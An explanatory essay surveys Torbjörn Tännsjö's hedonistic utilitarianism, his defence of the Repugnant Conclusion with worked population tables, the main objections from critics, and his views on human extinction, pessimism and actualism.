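# Torbjörn Tännsjö on hedonistic utilitarianism, the Repugnant Conclusion and the long-term future

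## Who is Torbjörn Tännsjö, and what does hedonistic utilitarianism claim?

Torbjörn Tännsjö, born in Västerås in 1946, is a Swedish moral philosopher who defends hedonistic utilitarianism. According to this theory, an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a greater sum of happiness minus unhappiness. Jeremy Bentham first stated the theory in the eighteenth century, and few philosophers hold it today. Tännsjö accepts implications that many critics take to refute it, including that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one.

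Tännsjö taught at Stockholm and held a research post in political philosophy before moving to Gothenburg, where he was professor of practical philosophy (the Swedish term for moral and political philosophy) from 1995 to 2001. In 2002 he took the Kristian Claëson chair in the same subject at Stockholm. Stockholm University lists him as emeritus since 2014, though the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's profile, *Torbjörn Tännsjö*, puts his retirement in 2016. He has also been an affiliated professor of medical ethics at the Karolinska Institutet, the medical university in Stockholm, and a member of the ethics council of Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare.

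Outside the university, Tännsjö is well known for his often disputed views on abortion, euthanasia and sport. According to the publisher of his second volume of memoirs, party leaders at one point demanded that he resign. The first volume, *Vänsterdocenten*, covers his life on the political left. Beckman's (2017) review mentions party meetings in Nacka, a brass band at demonstrations, and arguments over a new programme for the Left Party after the fall of the Berlin Wall. His later work combines politics and ethics. In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) connects inaction on global heating with the lack of a global government.

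His documented link to the Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm, is *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2017), by Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö, an encyclopedia entry on the population problem just mentioned. The institute lists it among its publications. Gustaf Arrhenius directs the institute, which has become a centre for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He and three colleagues there edited the field's standard handbook, according to the institute's page on *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. The institute also hosts a project on climate ethics and future generations, whose papers include work on whether adding more lives makes the world better.

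### The criterion of rightness

Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, calls a particular act right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done in the situation would have made the world better on the whole. Any act that is not right is wrong. An act is obligatory if every alternative would have made the world worse. On this view, only happiness makes a world better, and Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow hedonism*, restates the test in terms of the sum total of happiness in the universe.

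Tännsjö applies "right" and "wrong" only to concrete acts, meaning particular events that take place. This avoids a problem that the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström identified in the 1960s. Most versions of utilitarianism compare types of act, such as inviting a friend to dinner and not inviting him, and this can produce conflicting verdicts. Suppose that if the host invited his friend, he would do it by telephone, the call would go badly, and the outcome would be worse than if he hadn't invited him. Sending a written card, however, would delight the friend and turn out better than not inviting him. Then the host ought not to invite the friend, but ought to send the card, which is a way of inviting him. The conflict doesn't arise for concrete acts, because an actual invitation was either a telephone call or a card, and each is judged separately.

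Nobody can use this criterion directly, since nobody can trace all the effects of an act, let alone those of every alternative. Tännsjö therefore separates the criterion of rightness from the method a sensible person uses to decide. One such method is to maximise expected happiness. The agent lists the options, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. An act the agent believes passes this test is "subjectively right", though it may still be wrong, even disastrous.

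Tännsjö does not recommend that people calculate the consequences of every act. A driver who deliberates at every turn drives badly. Someone who has had a few drinks and wonders whether to drive home will probably decide to drive, so a flat rule against it is safer. Calculation also spoils love, though Tännsjö allows that there may come a time to think about divorce. A person known never to give in to threats will receive fewer of them. People with these good habits will sometimes do the wrong thing, which Tännsjö calls blameless wrongdoing.

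This answers the old complaint that utilitarians must be cold calculators. But it leaves the theory offering less practical guidance than one might expect, because Tännsjö has no proof that trying to maximise expected happiness works better in the long run than other policies. He admits that, for all anyone knows, flipping a coin might work as well. He defends trying anyway on the grounds that people who do so are at least attending to what matters morally.

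### Happiness and its unit

Tännsjö uses "happiness" to mean how a creature's situation feels to it from moment to moment. He rejects the popular alternative view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. He says an increase in happiness may be a reason to want something, but the wanting is distinct from the happiness.

Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who dominates population ethics, objected that pleasures have no common quality. Quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy do not feel alike. Tännsjö replies that hedonists need no shared sensation, because every experience has some hedonic tone, which people notice when their situation changes for better or worse. He also considers Freud, who refused strong painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. On Tännsjö's view, this shows only that Freud was not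 a hedonist, since he ranked his options by something other than how they felt. Tännsjö later added that John Stuart Mill's "higher" pleasures have no place in the theory, since anyone who ranks pleasures by quality is relying on a value other than pleasure. His reply to Parfit is slightly incomplete, because people could be able to tell when they feel better even if these improvements did not all lie on the single scale required to add them up.

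For the scale Tännsjö turns to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 proposed the just noticeable difference as a unit. To value a change in someone's life, divide the time after it into the shortest moments the person can notice, count the just noticeable steps between the old state and the new one at each moment, and add the counts. Then add the totals for everyone affected:

value of a change = sum over individuals of (sum over moments of steps gained or lost)

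The moments are moments of time as a person experiences it. If a drowning person relives their whole life in a second, that second may hold a great deal of value.

Tännsjö argues that a hedonist must count even differences too small to notice, so he takes the smallest of these, the least sub-noticeable difference, as his unit instead of the just noticeable difference. If we call this unit a hedon, the value of a life is its net sum of hedons.

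His reason is a puzzle about a lawn. One person takes a short cut across it, gets home sooner, and does no visible damage. The same is true of a second person and a third, if the lawn is compared with how it looked just before each crossing. Yet after three crossings the lawn looks worse than it did when untouched, and the many people who enjoy looking at it have lost more than the walkers gained. If only noticeable losses count, each crossing made things better, even though the three together made things worse. Tännsjö concludes that the onlookers must have lost something at each step without noticing. Such losses can be detected indirectly. A person who can't tell state A from state B, or B from C, may still be able to tell A from C, which means there was an unnoticed difference between A and B or between B and C.

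Bergström objected that a utilitarian should not count an unnoticed increase in well-being as an increase. The lawn example is a fair answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that people who make finer distinctions would count for more. Tännsjö accepts part of this, since he thinks creatures capable of more feeling do count for more and should. But he uses his smaller unit so that people don't count for less merely because they are bad at noticing changes. If two people go through the same two-step improvement, and one notices both steps while the other notices a single change, both have gained two hedons.

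It is harder to explain why one person's hedon should equal another's. Tännsjö says this is a normative stipulation, which the theory needs and no measurement could establish. He has therefore shown how comparisons between people could make sense, given a moral assumption about what to treat as equal. He also conjectures that every real difference can be revealed by some further comparison, but concedes that this can't be tested in practice. Economists have continued to work with Edgeworth's idea. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, start from the just noticeable differences that show up in people's choices, and they quote a colleague's remark that the stronger kinds of comparison take "an increasing degree of pure faith". Tännsjö would not want his unit derived from people's choices. In a 2015 article, he warned against the decision theorist's standard measure, which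 infers utility from preferences among gambles, because any special moral weight on the worst off might already be hidden in the numbers.

Counting unnoticeable differences leads to what Tännsjö calls the "ultra repugnant conclusion", a name Parfit suggested to him. Suppose that torturing one person destroys ten million hedons but gives one hedon each to eleven million people who are already very happy. Torture then yields the better total, although none of the eleven million would notice any benefit at the time. Tännsjö accepts this conclusion. He suspects that people recoil from it because they cannot imagine very large numbers, and argues that the small gains are still real.

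### The experience machine and the killing of the innocent

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while the user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, and he concluded that something must matter to us besides how our lives feel.

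Tännsjö doubts that people would refuse Nozick's experience machine, since plenty of people drink alcohol knowing that it is dangerous and hard to give up. Those who would refuse may be afraid of the machine's operators or of being stuck, and he suggests changing the case so that users wake once a year and can leave. His main objection is to inferring what is good for people from what they want, an inference that hedonists reject. Nozick later said that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it, but Tännsjö answers that this merely states the conclusion.

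That last reply seems too strong. Tännsjö himself treats considered moral judgements as evidence, and many people surely judge, on reflection, that the life in the tank is worse. He needs a reason to distrust that judgement. The fear of malicious operators is such a reason, but it applies only to people whose reluctance would fade once the machine was safe.

Tännsjö answers the crude objection that a hedonist can find nothing wrong with painlessly killing a man in his sleep if nobody ever finds out by pointing out that the killer takes away all the happiness in the rest of the man's life. But he says the killing would be morally all right in a thought experiment where the killer also creates a new person who will be at least as happy. His case against murder in the real world is indirect. People have a strong, evolved wish to go on living, and they would live in fear if others felt free to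 consider murder. A good society therefore bans and punishes murder, and brings up children never to see it as a solution. Abortion and voluntary euthanasia need not cause the same fear, and Tännsjö considers it a strength of hedonistic utilitarianism that it treats them differently from murder.

The argument from fear strongly supports a rule against killing and a character unwilling to kill, but it hardly counts against a single secret killing that really would raise total happiness. Tännsjö has to say that such a killing is right, though a good person would not do it. He says the same about sacrificing some people for others, and rejects a principle his colleague Ragnar Ohlsson had defended, that it is never right to sacrifice one happy person to make any number of already very happy people happier still. The theory requires self-sacrifice too, so a woman without family or other responsibilities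 who could save five strangers by giving up her life acts wrongly if she declines.

### Intuitions as evidence

Tännsjö is a moral realist, which means he thinks there are moral facts that people can be right or wrong about. To decide whether a moral theory is true, he tests it roughly as scientists test their theories. Judgements about particular cases serve as data, a principle is supported when it explains them, and both can be revised until they fit together. He calls this coherentism, and the basic idea comes from John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's most influential critics.

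Tännsjö discusses at length a difficulty in applying it to utilitarianism. The ideal evidence would be an act that is plainly right and also produces the most happiness, but nobody can ever observe that an act produces the most happiness. So he looks for indirect evidence. People can judge imagined cases in which the outcomes are given. They can also be confident that certain acts, such as boiling a child in oil for no reason, do not make the world as happy as it could be, and the theory explains why those acts are wrong. At the end of the book he describes part of this defence as "quite indirect and somewhat shaky".

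Tännsjö tests intuitions by learning where they come from and seeing whether they still count as evidence. He calls this cognitive psychotherapy, a term he took from the American philosopher Richard Brandt, who had applied it to desires. One example in the 1998 book is the feeling many people have that human contentment is worth more than the equal contentment of some other creature. Tännsjö thinks this feeling loses its force once one reflects that human nature is the product of blind natural selection and is still changing.

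Tännsjö used the method on a larger scale in *Taking Life* (2015). Charlotte Newey writes in her review that he calls it "Applied Ethics (Turned Upside Down)". Applied ethicists usually take a theory and work out what it implies about, say, abortion. Tännsjö starts from considered intuitions about different kinds of killing and asks which theory explains them best. He concludes that act utilitarianism does.

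The result then depends heavily on which intuitions one subjects to therapy. Natural selection presumably also helped produce the conviction that pain is bad, yet Tännsjö keeps that conviction. Knowing the origin of a belief discredits it only if there is some reason to think that this origin misleads people, and that reason has to be found case by case.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The intuition that has received the most scrutiny concerns population size. Tännsjö's theory is a total view. Total views rank populations by a sum over all lives, so adding a life worth living makes the world better, other things equal. For a hedonist, a life is worth living if it contains more happiness than unhappiness, which requires a zero point on the scale. Following Sidgwick, Tännsjö puts it where pleasure passes into displeasure, and gives that neutral state the same value as being unconscious or not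 existing. He accepts this "hesitantly" and again calls it a stipulation.

Parfit saw that such a view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives his 1984 formulation, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, we can imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". Philosophers call the first population the A world and the second the Z world.

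The arithmetic is short. Let the A world contain 10 billion people with 1,000 hedons each, and let each life in the Z world contain just one hedon more happiness than unhappiness. (The figures are only for illustration.)

| | People | Hedons per life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 trillion |
| Z world | 11 trillion | 1 | 11 trillion |

The Z world has the larger total, so on a total view it is better. Making the people in the A world happier would not change this, because a larger Z world could still have a higher total. At a million hedons each, the people in A would have a total of 10 quadrillion, which a Z world of 11 quadrillion people would exceed. In general, if lives in A are n times as good as lives in Z, the Z world is better once it has more than n times as many people. Parfit found this conclusion unacceptable and spent years looking for a theory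 that avoids it. In 1998, Tännsjö called the conclusion "unsought, but acceptable".

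## Why does Tännsjö think the Repugnant Conclusion is true?

In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2002) argued that the conclusion is true, not just acceptable. His main argument doesn't assume utilitarianism. It moves from the A world to something close to the Z world through a series of changes, each of which looks like an improvement even to people with no theory about sums of happiness. He restated the argument in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), where he admits to being "a bit annoyed by the slander" of the conclusion.

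Most of the argument was already in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but Parfit left out the first step and never used the argument to defend the conclusion. The American philosopher Michael Huemer published a similar defence in 2008. He coined the term "benign addition" for a change that makes all existing people better off and adds new people whose lives are worth living.

### From the A world towards the Z world

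Tännsjö gives no figures, but small numbers make the argument easier to follow. In this example, ten people start with 10 hedons each. A benign addition raises them to 11 each and brings ten more people into existence with 3 each. A levelling then puts all twenty at 8, so the better-off lose 3 each and the worse-off gain 5 each. Twenty more people are then added with 2 hedons each, and a second levelling puts all forty at 6.

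| Change | Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Addition | 10 at 11, 10 at 3 | 140 | 7 |
| Levelling | 20 at 8 | 160 | 8 |
| Addition | 20 at 8, 20 at 2 | 200 | 5 |
| Levelling | 40 at 6 | 240 | 6 |

At the equal stages the total rises from 100 to 160 to 240, while the average falls from 10 to 8 to 6. Further rounds produce ever more people with ever lower happiness. (Tännsjö carries out each levelling at the same time as the next addition. The table separates them to show who gains and who loses.)

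The more familiar version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the newcomers without helping anyone else, and its premise is only that this doesn't make the world worse. That leaves a gap, because if some populations can't be compared, "not worse" doesn't mean "at least as good". The extra hedon for the original ten closes the gap by making the first change an improvement. The second addition in the table includes no such gain, but raising the twenty from 8 to 9 would provide one. Levelling at 6 would then take 3 hedons from each of the twenty and still give each newcomer 4.

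However, a series of falling welfare levels doesn't have to reach the bottom. Broome (2025) makes this objection to a related argument of Parfit's in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*. Parfit's premise was that for any population of people with good lives, some much larger population with slightly worse lives would be better. If we apply this premise repeatedly, the welfare levels might run 10, 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, always falling but never reaching 6. The premise therefore doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

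Tännsjö's chain avoids this problem because levelling lets the steps stay large. If we start with a population at 1,000 hedons each, add an equal number of people at 300, and level everyone at 800, each person in the first group loses 200 and each person in the second gains 500. The same proportions work in every later round, and after 21 rounds each life is down to about 9 hedons. To stop the chain, a critic has to find a round in which the addition or the levelling fails to make things better.

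### Are the steps really improvements?

The chain works only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A. The philosopher Stuart Rachels gave up transitivity to resist the argument. Tännsjö thinks that resisting the argument does not justify giving up transitivity. He believes that one state of affairs is better than another because each contains a definite amount of value and the first contains more. Rachels could reject that view of value, so the reply is not decisive. But someone who ranks B above A, C above B and A above C has no best option among the three, which is a serious problem if the ranking is meant to guide a choice.

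Each addition also makes an equal population unequal. Tännsjö argues that egalitarians should not mind, since the worse-off newcomers would otherwise not have existed, are glad to exist, and have no complaint. This answers an egalitarian who objects to inequality on behalf of its victims. An egalitarian who thinks an unequal world is worse in itself, whether or not anyone can complain, could still reject the first addition. But they would have to hold that the inequality outweighs a gain to every existing person, even though the next step removes the inequality.

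Other opponents reject the same addition for different reasons. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by happiness per person, reject it because the average falls from 10 to 7. Critical-level theorists hold that a new life improves the world only if it lies above some level higher than zero. If that level is 5, and we count only the hedons above or below it, the first addition lowers the value of the population from 50 to 40. The drawback is that a change which benefits everyone already alive, and adds only people whose lives are worth living, makes the world worse. Parfit (2016) noted that critical-level theorists still accept a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion, since an enormous population just above the critical level can be better than a very happy one.

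I think there is a deeper difficulty in how Tännsjö judges the steps.

He looks at the "necessary" people, those who exist whichever option the agent takes. In the first addition, these are the original ten, who all gain. In the levelling, they are all twenty, and the gains exceed the losses. Each step is therefore an improvement when judged by the welfare of the necessary people. But only the original ten exist in both the first and last rows of the table, and each of them has fallen from 10 to 6, so by the same test the final world is worse than the first.

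Tännsjö holds that an agent who can produce only one of two worlds ought to produce the better one, other things equal. So on his view, someone who could choose between the first row and the last ought to choose the last, even though the original ten would be worse off. The ten might object that the thirty newcomers have a claim on them only because somebody created the newcomers.

Tännsjö can reply that the direct comparison ignores thirty people whose lives are worth living. This is fair, but it assumes that their happiness counts in favour of creating them, which is much of what the total view claims. Broome believes that most non-philosophers see adding a person to the world as neither good nor bad, and people who do would not accept that assumption. But they still have to say which row of the table is worse than the one above it, and no row is an easy choice.

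### Explaining the intuition away

Many people still find the conclusion obviously false. Tännsjö responds with cognitive psychotherapy, his test of whether an intuition survives knowledge of its origins. An intuition can fail the test by disappearing. It can also persist without counting as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows optics.

People who reject the conclusion may be asking themselves which world they would like to live in. They would obviously choose the A world, but Tännsjö considers the question irrelevant. Anyone who insists on it should also ask how likely they would be to exist. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that each of the 11 trillion people in the Z world had an equal chance of being one of the 10 billion in the A world. A 1 in 1,100 chance of 1,000 hedons is worth about 0.9 hedons, less than the certain 1 hedon in Z.

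Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth objected that the probabilities Tännsjö suggested were arbitrary. They have a point, since giving every possible person an equal chance and counting non-existence as zero reproduces the comparison of totals. Tännsjö replied that the probabilities reflect intuitions about fairness, and that even if they don't, people should stop asking where they would like to live.

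He also argues, as Broome had, that nobody can grasp the numbers in the Z world well enough to judge it. This can't fully explain why people find the conclusion repugnant. Ten people with 1,000 hedons each have a smaller total than 11,000 people with one hedon each, and 11,000 people would fit in a small town. Someone who still prefers the ten isn't doing so because the numbers are too large to grasp. Tännsjö himself claims only a limited result, since he doesn't expect people to start finding the Z world intuitively better. He says that anyone who does has probably derived the judgement from a theory, so it has no value as evidence.

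### Are ordinary lives close to Z lives?

Tännsjö's most disputed suggestion is that lives in the Z world might resemble ordinary lives, with ups and downs that add up to perhaps +1 hedon. John Mackie had the idea first. Ryberg (2004) defends it in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, arguing that even a privileged person's day is mostly close to neutral, and that selective memory and an evolved urge to stay alive make people overrate their lives.

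The Danish philosopher Thomas Søbirk Petersen disagrees. In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, he imagines a privileged man who loses an arm and replaces golf and tennis with chess and darts, which he enjoys much less. Petersen argues that the man's life is surely still worth living, so it can't have been barely worth living before. Tännsjö had answered cases like this by reporting that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were different but no worse after they adapted. Petersen accepts that this is often true. But he had taught philosophy for a year at a day centre for people with mental illness, and everyone he spoke to there said their life was worth living but significantly worse than before the illness.

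People's reports about their own lives don't settle the matter for either side, because if people overrate their lives, as Ryberg argues, the reports Tännsjö relies on are as unreliable as Petersen's. The size of the unit is a bigger problem for Tännsjö. Since a hedon is too small to notice, one pleasant afternoon could add many of them. If ordinary lives did cluster around zero, they would still be scattered widely on both sides of it, and very few would be at +1.

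*Varför Tännsjö bör bli vegetarian* ("Why Tännsjö should become a vegetarian"), a short Swedish critique, uses Tännsjö's suggestion that human lives are barely worth living to challenge his defence of eating meat. In 2008 he told the magazine *Fokus* that eating meat isn't wrong if the animals have a good life and a good death, and that few lives, animal or human, are so bad that it would be better if they had never existed. The critique identifies three claims that can't all be true: human lives are barely worth living, animals in the meat industry have lives worth living, and human lives are much better than the lives of those animals. The third seems hard to deny, so Tännsjö has to give up one of the others.

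Tännsjö could reply that his remark was about animals that people treat well, and that many animals in the industry have lives not worth living. But the remark fits poorly with his 2020 paper, which raises the possibility that "many ordinary lives are worth not living".

One objection, which Petersen credits to Nils Holtug and Gustaf Arrhenius, is that even if ordinary lives are like Z lives, the comparison that matters is between Z and A. Arrhenius asks us to suppose that everyone now alive has very low positive welfare, and to choose between a huge increase in population at that level and a huge increase in welfare for the same number of people. He finds the increase in welfare obviously better. Petersen is less sure. He compares the choice to one between a drug that would make one's father very happy from the age of 70 to 120 and having a child with an ordinary privileged life, and he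 doesn't find the drug obviously better.

Petersen finds a second argument in Tännsjö's work, that if our lives are like those in Z, we can't imagine lives in A and so can't call the Z world worse. Petersen replies that philosophers regularly test principles on cases that are merely logically possible. Being unable to picture a life of 1,000 hedons may weaken an intuition about it, but it doesn't prevent a comparison.

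### Whales, Mozart and muzak

In the 2020 paper, Tännsjö presents a new argument based on a "principle of unrestricted instantiation". He says we should trust the abstract intuition that the Z world is worse only if it holds for every concrete way of filling in the two worlds. If the intuition depends on some special feature of an example, that feature is what really concerns us.

Tännsjö imagines an A world of ten billion blue whales. Each one feeds on krill for eighty years, never hungry or worried and never fully unconscious, and accumulates about 1,000 hedons. The Z world contains billions and billions of ordinary people. They spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed by such things as bereavement, unrequited love and fear of the future, and a third quite happy, so each life sums to +1. Tännsjö doubts that the A world still seems better when described this way. He answers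 the objection that this is prejudice against animals by saying that whales arouse strong sympathy.

A reader who prefers the human world may value love and art for more than the happiness they bring. If so, the example casts doubt on hedonism as much as on the intuition about numbers. Tännsjö would say this supports his diagnosis, because such a reader is responding to something other than population size.

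He applies the same diagnosis to Parfit, who imagined that on the way from A to Z people lose Mozart, Bach and excellent food, and end up with muzak (bland background music) and potatoes. Parfit suggested that no increase in numbers could make up for this loss. Tännsjö replies that both worlds could have the best things. People in Z might have to work so hard for them that their lives come to +1, while people in A enjoy them without that work. Parfit admitted that the conclusion is "less repugnant" if Z keeps all the best things in life. Parfit also discussed a "roller-coaster" Z world, in which great goods barely outweigh great evils, but Tännsjö calls this metaphor demagogical.

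Arrhenius's "very repugnant conclusion" adds suffering to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any very happy population and any number of terrible lives, a population of those terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better. The A world in the earlier example totals 10 trillion hedons. A billion people at −1,000 hedons each and 12 trillion at +1 total 11 trillion, so the total view ranks them higher.

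Tännsjö tries to make this less shocking by imagining that the people with terrible lives suffer only mildly, losing a net hedon every eighty years, but live for many hundreds of years. At that rate, however, a life would have to last 80,000 years to reach −1,000 hedons, far longer than he imagines. He accepts that the conclusion may seem repugnant if the people suffer terribly at each moment, but says the concern is then with intense suffering and not with numbers.

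### Is one repugnant case enough?

Tännsjö concedes that the Repugnant Conclusion would be false if there were even one A world that no Z world could beat, because the conclusion covers every A world.

A muzak-and-potatoes world that seems worse than A doesn't meet that condition, because some other Z world, with a little Mozart in each life, might still be better than A. The muzak world is a greater threat to hedonistic utilitarianism, which implies that a large enough muzak world is better than A. If even one such ranking is wrong, Tännsjö's theory is false, even if the whale example is harmless.

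Tännsjö replies that a total view can give extra weight to higher pleasures or to severe suffering. If each hedon in the A world counts a hundred times as much because it comes from Mozart, the A world is worth 1,000 trillion, but a Z world of 1,100 trillion people is still better. A view avoids the conclusion only if it holds that no amount of muzak can equal enough Mozart. Parfit himself saw that this is hard to defend, because Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak.

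This is a good defence of total views as a group, but not of hedonistic utilitarianism, which allows no such weights. To defend hedonistic utilitarianism, Tännsjö needs to show that the intuitions about higher pleasures and severe suffering are mistaken, and in 2020 he says only that he is "not sure" they stand up to scrutiny. He does observe that the idea of higher pleasures is hard to reconcile with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarianism, which Parfit was sympathetic to, gives less weight to benefits for people who already have the best things in life.

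### The wider debate

In 2004 Tännsjö and Ryberg edited *The Repugnant Conclusion: Essays on Population Ethics*, which reprinted the 2002 paper alongside defences of critical levels, person-affecting moralities and intransitivity. Parfit suggested in the book's postscript that philosophers might "quarantine" the paradoxes, so that problems in comparing populations of different sizes would not undermine the rest of ethics. Tännsjö later called this proposal ad hoc.

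Formal work has since shown that any theory that avoids the conclusion has to give up some other principle, as Budolfson and Spears explain in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022). Average utilitarianism doesn't even escape the underlying problem. Suppose a thousand people in the past had lives at −10 hedons. Adding ten people at 1,000 brings the overall average to zero, while adding 100,000 people at 1 brings it to about 0.9. Average utilitarianism therefore implies that it is better to add the larger group, whose lives are barely worth living.

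This is one of several considerations in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Tännsjö and Broome. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They add that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive.

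Zuber and colleagues don't say that the conclusion is true. They neither endorse nor oppose total utilitarianism or any population policy, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion would count in a theory's favour. Their reasons for signing the statement also differ. Some distrust the intuition, as Tännsjö does, while others think the conclusion is irrelevant to realistic choices or that "a life worth living" is too poorly defined to assess it. They also cite a late remark by Parfit, who called it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

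*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), an economics paper that cites the joint statement, still looks for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without accepting the "sadistic" one, on which adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. Although Broome signed the statement, he argued in 2025 that denying the Repugnant Conclusion is not at all implausible, and that Parfit's continuum argument gives no reason to accept it.

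## Would it matter if humanity went extinct?

If every life worth living makes the world better, then if humanity went extinct, the world would lose all the happiness that later generations would have had. In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö argues that preventing extinction is of the utmost importance, and that only a total view can explain why. The paper is mainly about global heating, which Tännsjö suspects politicians neglect partly because they think it doesn't matter whether humanity survives. He has no direct evidence for this, and his main explanation for the neglect is that each nation state looks after its own interests. But many philosophers have openly defended indifference to extinction, and he replies to pessimists, actualists and deep ecologists.

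### Pessimism

Pessimists believe that human life isn't worth living, so its end would be no loss. Socrates, facing death, said that even the king of Persia never had a day happier than a night of dreamless sleep. Schopenhauer held that frustrated desires are bad but satisfied ones have no positive value. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige concludes that a single frustrated desire makes a life worse than no life at all. Other pessimists add up happiness and unhappiness as Tännsjö does, but think there is more unhappiness.

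Epicurus asked why people who say life is not worth living don't kill themselves. Tännsjö finds the question too simple, because miserable people may think suicide is wrong, stay alive for their families, or falsely expect things to improve. He argues instead that creatures that are happy on the whole want to go on living, so natural selection should have made most people moderately happy most of the time, with occasional unhappiness steering them away from danger. He compares them to swimmers who keep going because their heads are just above the water. A false belief that life is good might keep people going equally well, but he answers that the easiest way to make people believe they are happy is to make them happy. He also thinks people can hardly be wrong about how they feel at a given moment, though they may misremember long stretches of their lives.

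This argument is too weak for his purpose. Natural selection can guide behaviour through differences in how a creature feels, wherever the zero point lies. A creature whose mood ranged from −10 in danger to −1 in safety would have as much reason to seek safety as one whose mood ranged from +1 to +10. Tännsjö might reply that a creature that always felt bad would give up, but he has just listed several reasons why miserable people don't.

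The question is pressing for Tännsjö because he has suggested that ordinary lives come to about +1 hedon. If the true figure were −1, adding up those lives would make extinction a gain. Bergström raises this possibility in a symposium on Tännsjö's book *Från despoti till demokrati* ("From despotism to democracy") in Filosofisk tidskrift (2025), a Swedish philosophy journal. He imagines a world government that follows Tännsjö's utilitarianism, comes to expect a terrible future, and blows up the planet to prevent the suffering. Tännsjö detects a pessimistic undertone in this but says that Bergström doesn't develop it. In the same symposium, he predicts that most people in the future, if there is one, will have lives well worth living. That prediction leaves more room for error about whether lives are worth living than a figure of +1 does, but such lives would no longer resemble those in the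 Z world.

Some pessimists accept that most lives contain more happiness than unhappiness, but give unhappiness extra weight. Suppose a life contains 60 hedons of happiness and 50 of unhappiness. Its net sum is +10, but if unhappiness counts one and a half times as much, the result is 60 − 75 = −15. Tännsjö admits that his reply to pessimism fails if prioritarianism, applied to moments within a life, is true. He says he has argued elsewhere that this implication makes prioritarianism less plausible. But a pessimist will see no problem with the implication, so the reply works only for people who are already optimists. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held an extreme version of the pessimist view. He thought human life contains evils so horrible that no sum of good could counterbalance them, so evidence about how happy people usually are could not answer him. Bergström called this idea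 "rather plausible" in 1978, as Simon Knutsson recounts on his website.

### Actualism

Actualists hold that only individuals who exist at some time count morally. On this view, someone who creates a miserable child wrongs that child, but someone who decides not to create a happy child wrongs nobody. Actualists can also argue that there will be a last generation whatever anyone does, since the sun won't sustain life forever, and that it matters only whether the ending is happy, not when it comes. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used this argument against Tännsjö and called human extinction a "pipa snus", a Finland-Swedish expression for a trifle. Tännsjö strongly disagrees. In *Filosofisk tröst* ("Philosophical consolation"), his 2015 book on death, he calls the final end of all sentient life in the universe the one truly terrible death, according to the summary in SCAS News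 (2015), the Swedish Collegium's newsletter.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risks (risks of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), compares humanity to a person who steps into traffic. The person's life is shorter and therefore worse, and the same would be true of humanity's if it went extinct. Tännsjö doesn't think this refutes actualism, because unless Ord gives special importance to the human species, he is already assuming a total view.

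One of Tännsjö's own examples has a similar weakness. In a 2015 essay, which Gawker published as *Here's the Philosophy Essay Vox Found Too Upsetting to Publish*, he argues that if the Genesis story were true, actualists would have to say that Adam and Eve could permissibly have remained childless, even though billions of happy people would then never have lived. But an actualist can accept that conclusion. In the 2021 paper, where the example is about God deciding whether to create anyone at all, Tännsjö concedes that it seems to presuppose what it should prove.

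Tännsjö has a stronger objection to actualism, based on a choice between having a baby at 15 and having one at 35. If a girl has a baby at 15, the child will have a harder life but be glad to exist, and the different child she could have had at 35 will never exist to complain. Actualists therefore can't say she did anything wrong, while Tännsjö thinks she clearly ought to wait. *Who Cares?* contains a larger version, in which actualism permits someone to create a population with lives barely worth living instead of an equally large population of other people with terrific lives.

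This is a serious problem for actualism, but a person could agree with Tännsjö about the baby and still think that having children is optional. Algander (2023), in *Bör vi skapa lyckliga människor?* ("Should we create happy people?"), examines that position with three options:

- create nobody
- create a person at welfare level 5
- create the same person at level 10

Many people would say that creating nobody is fine, but that creating the person at 5 is wrong when 10 is available. If 10 becomes impossible, creating the person at 5 becomes permissible. So the moral difference between creating nobody and creating someone at 5 depends on whether a third option exists, which is odd. Defenders of this position often compare having children to making promises, since nobody has to make a promise but anyone who does should keep it. Algander replies that promises don't show the same oddity, because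 breaking a promise stays wrong whichever other option disappears. He concludes that defenders must accept the oddity and still need to explain it, but not that their position is false. If they can explain it and extend the position to cases with different possible children, they could accept Tännsjö's verdict about the 15-year-old and still permit everyone to stop having children.

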